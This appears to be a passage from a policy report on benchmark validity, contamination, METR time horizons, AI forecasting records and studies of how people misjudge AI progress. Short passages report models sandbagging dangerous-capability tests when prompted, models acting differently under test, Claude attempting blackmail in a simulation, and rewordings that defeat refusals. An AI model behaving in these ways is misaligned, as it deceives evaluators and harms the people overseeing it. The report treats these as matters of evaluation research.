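A simpler way to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. In a 2023 check described by Eriksson and colleagues, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, if they were published before September 5, 2021, but solved none of the later ones. In a 2024 study that their review cites, developers had reported on overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

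### Saturation and selective reporting

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it no longer separates them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Saturation this high was only somewhat less common among newer benchmarks, at 42.9% of those less than two years old compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

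Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain saturation with a simple mathematical model in which a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI systems. A question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, doesn't show which is better. As systems improve, fewer questions on a fixed test are hard enough to be useful.

People keep using tests after they become saturated. RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that it was still widely used beyond 2024.

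Companies also choose which results to publish, and sometimes which model to test. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Someone using only one of those models would not have got the performance the full set of scores implied.

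Branford and Kraft also criticise OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, both organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft's claim that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of evaluation goes too far, because they give no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But outsiders who read the FrontierMath score at the time did not know that they were relying on a promise.

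### GPT-4 and the bar exam

How a model ranks against people depends on which people it is compared with. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Its score, 298 out of 400, was reported as around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024) kept that score but changed the comparison group in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

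| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | About 90th | Not given |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th or 48th (the article gives both) | 15th |

GPT-4 looks best against the February candidates because most of them had failed the exam in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored 34 points above the February median but only 16 above the July median. The figures for first-time candidates and for those who passed are rougher, because the exam's organisers don't publish the distribution of scores and Martínez had to assume a bell curve. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but had doubts about how the original researchers graded its essays.

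Two of those researchers, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, rejected the criticism and called the 90th percentile conservative, partly because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). But most of the gap between the 90th and 48th percentiles comes from which test takers GPT-4 is compared with, and the right comparison depends on the decision. An exam board worried about cheating might compare the model with everyone who took the exam, while a court deciding whether people can safely rely on AI for legal advice should compare it with those who passed.

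Even the right percentile would be little evidence of how well a model does legal work. Martínez notes that the exam doesn't test the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't spend their time on multiple-choice questions. Test questions also tend to be worded more tidily than what the public writes. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, varied the wording and formatting of dangerous requests from a safety benchmark without changing the meaning. In the fairly small open models they tested, trivial changes such as different capitalisation sometimes turned a refusal into compliance.

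### Why a low score can mislead

A low score can also mislead, because it may understate a model's abilities. For a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, believing such a score may be a worse mistake than believing one that is too high. Scores can be too low because the model was given weak instructions, among other causes. Martínez found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam when he gave it examples and had it reason step by step than when he only asked the questions.

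Poor tools can also lower scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 the organisation overhauled the software that models use to take the test and the limits on how much text they can process. When it retested important models, their scores rose significantly. An official who compared scores from before and after the overhaul would have mistaken the effect of better testing for an improvement in the models.

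A developer may also want a low score if a high one would bring regulation. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities but well on tests of harmless ones. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use even if no one tells it to.

### Where the law relies on benchmarks

Benchmarks help decide which models face the EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, these rules apply to models with "high impact capabilities", which assessors establish with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself.

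High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, benchmarks for assessing them should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. At a minimum, one would expect a strong predictor to have been compared with a more realistic setting, but only 31.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed made this comparison for their benchmark.

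Eriksson and colleagues point out that the Act also expects benchmarks to help show that high-risk AI systems are accurate, robust and secure. In the United States, the National Security Agency plans to use a secret benchmark to sort AI systems in a similar way.

Existing benchmarks may not cover what these laws address. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from popular benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies in the AI Act's scheme of systemic risks, and found a "profound misalignment" between the two.

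Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest how the Commission could apply Article 51 with the tests it has. They propose combining scores from varied benchmarks using principal components analysis, a statistical method for weighting the scores so that their total best captures the differences between models. Their report, part of the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also recommends expert oversight, updates every six months and safeguards against deliberate underperformance. A combined score depends less on any single faulty test, but it can't remove a fault that most of the tests share, such as contamination.

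### Whether benchmarks can support regulation

Stanovsky and colleagues think regulators should stop treating benchmarks as proof of safety. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers understand what determines the outcome of a crash, so they can expect a car that withstands one at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a model that passes one set of questions may fail a slightly different set. The researchers would instead classify AI by its use, requiring human oversight for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and clear warnings for the rest.

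One reply draws on Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework. On their account, validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a test rather than to the test itself, and people can narrow a conclusion until the evidence supports it. Some conclusions don't need a theory of causes. If the test cases are a large random sample of the cases a system will handle, its error rate on the test is a good estimate of its error rate in use. A hospital could test a diagnostic system on a random sample of its own recent scans and get a useful estimate, provided that its patients and equipment don't change much.

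The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can sample the situations that matter. The hospital more or less can, but the developer of a frontier model can't, because the model has tools and millions of users, some of whom are searching for the one phrasing that gets round its safeguards. An average over test questions is little evidence about that worst case, so Stanovsky and colleagues are right that a good score isn't grounds for certifying such a model as safe. Sorting AI by use doesn't solve the problem either, since a general-purpose model may be able to break into networks whatever its owner bought it for.

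Benchmarks are better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-secured test network, it can do so under those conditions, even if the test is unrepresentative. A failure to break in proves much less. Using tests to pick out models for closer inspection, as Article 51 does, is therefore easier to justify than letting a company release a model because it passed. Such a law still needs a way to catch dangerous models that score low, which the AI Act provides through its computing threshold and the Commission's power to designate models. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't yet be the only source, or even the main source, of the assurance policymakers want, and that regulators need a standard way to assess which benchmarks to trust.

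Regulators who commission their own tests have to decide how much to keep secret. Publishing the questions invites contamination, but keeping them secret stops outsiders from finding faults by reading the problems, as engineers did with SWE-bench Verified. Esposito and Zhang recommend protecting the questions while publishing the procedures and putting independent people in charge. A regulator could also let outside reviewers audit the secret questions and publish each set after retiring it.

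None of these studies tested how officials read scores. Eriksson and colleagues warn against disproportionate trust in benchmarks, but their evidence is about the tests, not how people interpret the results. Researchers could study that at little cost by telling some legislative staff that a model reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam and telling others that it reached the 48th percentile among those who passed. They could then compare the rules the two groups recommend and count how many people in each ask whom the model was compared with.

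### Questions to ask of a score

An official who finds a benchmark score in a briefing can ask:

- What exactly did the testers test? They should be able to name the model version, its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts it had.
- What were the tasks? It helps to read three of them and ask somebody who does that kind of work whether they look familiar.
- Could the model have learned the answers in training? A good reply compares its results on older tasks with those on tasks published after its training data ends.
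- Who checked the grading, and for how many of the tasks?
- Who or what is the comparison group, and is it the right one for this decision?
- How large is the margin of error, and does the test still separate the best models?
- Who paid for the test, who chose it, and what other results did the company leave out?
- If the score is low, how hard did the testers try to get a higher one?
- What score would lead to a different decision? If a licence depends on the answer, the regulator should settle it before the results arrive.

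## Trend data and forecasting records

A benchmark score describes one model on one date, and that model may be outdated before a law takes effect. Officials therefore also need to know roughly how fast models improve. They can look at measurements of past progress and at old forecasts, which show how accurately informed people have predicted the pace.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

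METR starts with tasks that a program can grade. The first set had 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. One data conversion task takes them 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading-strategy testing tool 30-fold takes eight hours.

Professionals with about five years' experience then attempt the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt counts for less. For some tasks it has no usable times and relies on an estimate. Next, an AI agent (a model with tools for running programs) attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

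p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, since p is 1/2 when t / h is 1. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with logarithms, as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the logistic function.

For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the formula gives a 77% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 80%, is 24 minutes. That is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

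Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The time horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. In May it put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and METR then added no new models to the chart for six months. An official who looked at it in October could easily have concluded that progress had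 stopped.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a work week, and the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Those figures come from The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

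### What a doubling time implies

A horizon that doubles every d months will be 2^(m/d) times as long after m months. Suppose the best model today has a one-hour horizon, and the best model seven months ago had a half-hour horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, after 24 months it will be 2^(24/7), or about 11 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will be 2^6, or 64 hours. A reader who assumes the horizon will instead keep rising by half an hour every seven months will expect under three hours.

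Small differences in the doubling time therefore change projections substantially. Shortening it from 4 months to 3.6 raises the 24-month projection from 64 hours to about 102. The estimate also depends on which years and tasks it covers. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models had not changed. Journalists also mix up the periods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but the main figure in the original paper was seven months.

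During the 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act, time horizons would grow about sixfold if they doubled every seven months, as they used to, and 32-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months. A 32-fold increase in task length doesn't mean 32 times the danger, but a legislator who considers the delay acceptable at the slower pace might reasonably reject it at the faster one.

### Common misreadings

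METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a model's time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works unaided for eight hours, as people often assume. Agents usually take a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete. Many short jobs also don't add up to a long task, so METR would treat 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

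A second mistake is to treat the horizon as the length of task that one can safely hand over, since the model fails half the time at that length. The formula implies that the two-hour model above would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about half a minute, although METR has too few very short tasks to check this. Trying again may not help much, because the model might always fail the particular two-hour job an agency cares about. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

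Results on software also do not necessarily carry over to other work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differ greatly between fields. METR also times people who are new to each task, as a freelancer would be. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only a few minutes' work for an experienced employee.

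Most office work is also harder to grade than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those two results are probably more relevant than the 40-hour figure to a legislator who wants to know when AI could replace a policy analyst. The 40-hour figure matters more to a legislator who worries about hacking, where success is easy to check.

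### Criticisms of the chart

The chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Statisticians and bloggers examined the chart closely during 2026 and criticized its individual values, its scale, the shape of its curve and its relation to real work.

The individual values are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the test had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. METR also treats its human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's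 failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope of the trend. The reanalysis couldn't test for one possible bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their times would understate how hard the long tasks are.

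Nguyen and Fithian question the scale. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to curve, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both have gained a factor of ten. Their estimates fit better than METR's, mainly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They don't challenge the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks, which METR has now added, could bring new flat or steep stretches.

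*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenges the exponential trend by fitting an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, to METR's data on 15 leading models. The fitted curve's turning point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025. This kind of S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, and the best models in mid-2025 had time horizons of about two hours, so the curve's ceiling is roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in the same month the paper appeared, even at the bottom of its confidence interval. The fitted curve was therefore wrong, though Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't offering a forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their more general argument still stands. Several technologies that each level off can together look like one exponential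 if a new one arrives in time, as training models to reason did in 2024, but the trend so far doesn't guarantee that another will arrive.

Other critics compare the chart with work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes METR's direct measurements less than the extrapolation, which estimates a model's horizon from a separate index of benchmark scores. Some of the gap may also come from whose work was timed. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of staff who know the code, the 5-to-18-fold difference that METR found between its contractors and its maintainers could explain much of the 33-fold gap. Even so, it would be a mistake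 to use METR's hours directly in a forecast of how much office work AI will do.

Even if all of these criticisms are right, time horizons on well-specified software tasks have grown rapidly. Officials can be reasonably confident in the doubling time for the recent past, but can trust any one model's horizon only to within a factor of two or three.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR has also studied the pace of progress inside one company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October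 2025.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

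METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The cause matters for policy because, if AI is driving the acceleration, better AI could speed up further AI research, and a projection based on a fixed doubling time would then be too low. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

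Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress should want to see the full version. Short summaries also tend to omit the qualifications. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which leaves out the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

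The assessment also shows a problem with relying on companies' accounts of themselves. Anthropic published a risk report in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator relying on the August report would not have had this second opinion until November.

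### Who forecast well

Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected predictions about AI from experts and from superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Its 2022 tournament included questions about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Both groups underestimated progress on all three, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

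The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now asks new questions every month. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out.

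Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel answered questions about METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers, all for time horizons at an 80% success rate.

| Group | When AI will complete eight-hour tasks | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
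| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the other groups' forecasts. By November the longest 80% horizon was probably much higher. If GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, its 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. AI may already have reached the eight-hour mark that the median expert expected in 2030.

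The forecast rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December implies a doubling about every seven months. That matched METR's long-run figure, but the horizon had been doubling much faster among recent models. Doubling every four months from the same starting point would have given about 6.4 hours. The experts' forecast for eight-hour tasks was even more cautious, since even at seven months per doubling, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, well before 2030. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to predict too little growth when a quantity keeps doubling, would produce forecasts this low, but so would a considered belief that progress was about to slow.

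People who follow AI full-time have made the same mistake. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Less than two months later, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she judged her prediction much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by year-end. In November, METR found a horizon of 40 hours, well above her first guess but at the edge of her original range. Her second guess may turn out too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes about 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current pace.

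Some forecasts were clearly too fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalled seeing fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The fastest projection in the widely read scenario *AI 2027* was further off. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that it had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Even the Mythos result in May 2026 was under four hours.

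Forecasters who correct for overestimating AI progress can easily end up underestimating it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR's assessment of Anthropic implies. Mowshowitz also thinks this speedup is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose forecast for time horizons was too high. Soon after GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed over some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't prove either group wrong, because it covers one company and uses a different measure, but it came more than two years before the 2029 deadline.

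Nobody in these records has reliably predicted the pace of progress. Superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for eight-hour tasks, and so were probably closer, but the two groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost identical. Extrapolating the recent doubling time would have been more accurate than both groups in 2026, but it would be badly wrong in a year when progress slowed.

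### What the records tell us about officials

The panel reports answers from experts, superforecasters and the public, but not officials. A legislator who seldom reads about AI might answer like the public, which expected eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did. A committee aide who briefs members on AI every week might answer like an expert. Some officials have commented publicly on the trend, including White House AI adviser David Sacks in 2025, but a few remarks can't show what officials in general expect.

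The records are better evidence about the advice officials receive. An official who accepted the median expert's view in May 2026 would have mistakenly planned for eight-hour tasks in 2030. Asking for the range of views, the doubling time the forecast assumed, and the latest measurement would have helped more than deferring to expertise. An afternoon course could teach officials to ask for these, although it is unlikely to make them good forecasters.

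Officials can also make a decision depend less on any forecast. A law could bring in its strictest rules when a model reaches a stated result on an agreed test, instead of on a fixed date. Companies then wouldn't bear the cost early if progress is slow, and the rules wouldn't arrive late if it is fast. But the law would depend on the quality of the test, and METR's tasks became too easy for the best models within about 14 months of the first paper on them. Legislators would also have to give someone the money and authority to keep replacing the test.

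## Experiments on how people misjudge AI

The experts may have made low forecasts for time horizons because they misjudged exponential growth or because they had reasons to expect a slowdown. Experiments can separate such causes. Researchers give people the same numbers or text, except for one detail that varies at random, and compare their answers. Most participants are members of the public who earn a few dollars for answering questions online, so it is unclear how far the results apply to officials.

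### Drawing a straight line through a curve

Psychologists have studied exponential growth bias since the 1970s. Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria in which 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) judges an influential older study of how lay people extrapolate exponential growth to be seriously flawed, although researchers increasingly cite it. Experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic are better evidence because they used real, recent figures.

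*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans in March 2020 how many coronavirus cases the country had had on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 46%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had mistaken exponential growth for linear growth rather than simply underestimating how common the disease was. An official who thinks of AI progress this way might overrate the models of two years ago and underrate those of next year.

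*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) tested several corrections for this bias on 700 online participants in India. Participants were told that an unnamed country (the United States) had 338 cases on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10. They had to predict the number on day 35, which was actually 556,676.

| Group | Help that participants got | Average prediction for day 35 |
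|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 33,325 |
| Shorter steps | They predicted days 15, 20, 25 and 30 first | 118,844 |
| Numerical feedback | Shorter steps, plus the true figure and their error after each one | 495,668 |
| Graphical feedback | The same feedback, as graphs | 500,233 |
| Forecast range | Shorter steps, plus a range from a statistical model before each one | 480,460 |

Banerjee and Majumdar express the error as a share of the true rise between day 10 and day 35. The error was 94% in the baseline group and 77% in the group with shorter steps. In the other three groups it was not significantly different from zero.

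Those three results are less impressive than they look. The feedback groups had seen the true figure for day 30 before they predicted day 35, so they had to predict only five days ahead, while the baseline group had to predict 25. Participants given a forecast range could pick a number inside it. Both kinds of help clearly work while people have them, but participants may not have learned anything they could use on the next problem.

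Participants might also have expected a vaccine or a lockdown to slow the disease. To check this, Banerjee and Majumdar gave another group a series of numbers that grew in much the same way, with no mention of a disease. This group's predictions did not differ significantly from those of the shorter-steps group, so most of the error probably came from misjudging exponential growth.

Perfect arithmetic would also have given a wrong answer, because the growth slowed. Cases had been multiplying by about 3.7 every five days, and continuing at that rate to day 35 would have given about 3.3 million, six times the actual number. Someone reading a chart of AI progress has the same problem. After correcting the bias, they can work out what a trend implies if it continues, but not whether it will.

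### Cheaper corrections

Lammers and colleagues tested two corrections that need no feedback. In one experiment, they warned participants in three sentences that many people wrongly think cases increase at a constant pace, and that the number was actually doubling every three days. The warning partly corrected participants' view of how cases had grown over the past week. In the other experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number at four points along the way, three days apart. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who estimated only the day-15 number.

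Both corrections also increased support for social distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated the work with German students in November 2020, after people had lived with the virus for months. The bias was similarly strong, and a simple explanation again reduced it and raised approval of contact restrictions. The improved estimates are better evidence of judgement than the extra support for restrictions.

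People also make smaller errors when they are given a doubling time instead of a daily percentage. *Intuition and exponential growth* compares people told that a disease was growing by 26% a day with people told that it was doubling every three days, which is practically the same rate. In the first group, 90% gave biased answers, and the median was 15,000, when the correct answer was about 999,000. In the second group, 67% gave biased answers, and the median was 256,000, still only about a quarter of the correct number.

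Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to avoid it. In the experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of participants who had to estimate case numbers expected other people to guess too low, but they still made the same mistake themselves. Lammers and colleagues' warning may have worked because it included the doubling time, not because it told people about the bias.

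The evidence on graphs is mixed. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people underestimated growth most when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was well advanced, and that they were more accurate with a logarithmic scale. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, found that people showed less bias with plain numbers than with a graph. But in the experiment with feedback, people did equally well with both.

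None of these experiments was about AI. If their results carry over, whoever briefs a minister on AI progress should give a doubling time instead of an annual percentage, include the latest measurement, and work out the projection in steps. These changes are very easy to make. Copying the forecast range, the correction that needs least effort from the reader, would be riskier, because a range is only as reliable as the model behind it and nobody has yet forecast the pace of AI reliably. Banerjee and Majumdar got their range by fitting an exponential curve to the actual case figures, and they don't claim that the curve was the best model.

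### Describing AI in human terms

Critics of anthropomorphic language usually assume that words such as "thinks" and "decides" change what readers believe about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) tested this on US residents with no background in computer science. They analysed 815 of the 900 responses they collected between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants.

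Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of three articles, seven or eight pages in total. One pair of packets was about large language models, and another was about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. The content was the same within each pair, but Hou and colleagues added or removed verbs that suggest a human mind, and changed whether the AI was described as acting by itself or as a tool that people used. For example, in one version of an article, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

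A fifth packet contained explicit warnings about AI, which Hou and colleagues left as published. It included a news story about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaving Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

The questions covered much of what officials argue about. Participants read short stories in which AI use led to harm, such as one about a restaurant chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about allergies. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself by responsibility for the harm. They also gave their views on whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how far testing can prevent harm, and whether AI is good or bad for society.

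Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results were five times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Researchers commonly treat factors below 3 as inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

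When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of the 13 measures. The result for the other measure, on whether AI will equal human teachers, was inconclusive. Any immediate effect of the wording is therefore probably small.

The result is weaker for language models alone, the technology that matters most here. The evidence favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 measures, and there was weak evidence that the wording changed views of AI as a teacher. The other five measures were inconclusive. They included how responsible the AI itself is and whether people could lose control of it, the beliefs that critics of anthropomorphic language worry about most. The groups may also have differed slightly, because Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine reading questions wrong. This removed 38 of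 the 200 people who read about language models in plain terms but only 25 of the 200 who read the human-like version.

After reading the warnings, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on jobs and on the responsibility of users and developers hardly changed. Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of a control group. The lack of a control group matters little for the question about society, which was the same both times, but the questions about testing were different, and that may explain some of the drop in confidence.

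Asking different questions before and after may also have hidden an effect of the warnings. The second set of questions on losing control was more extreme than the first and included, for instance, whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Average agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings and by 0.29 to 0.75 points among the others. The warnings therefore probably made people more worried about control than they would otherwise have been, even though the before-and-after comparison was inconclusive.

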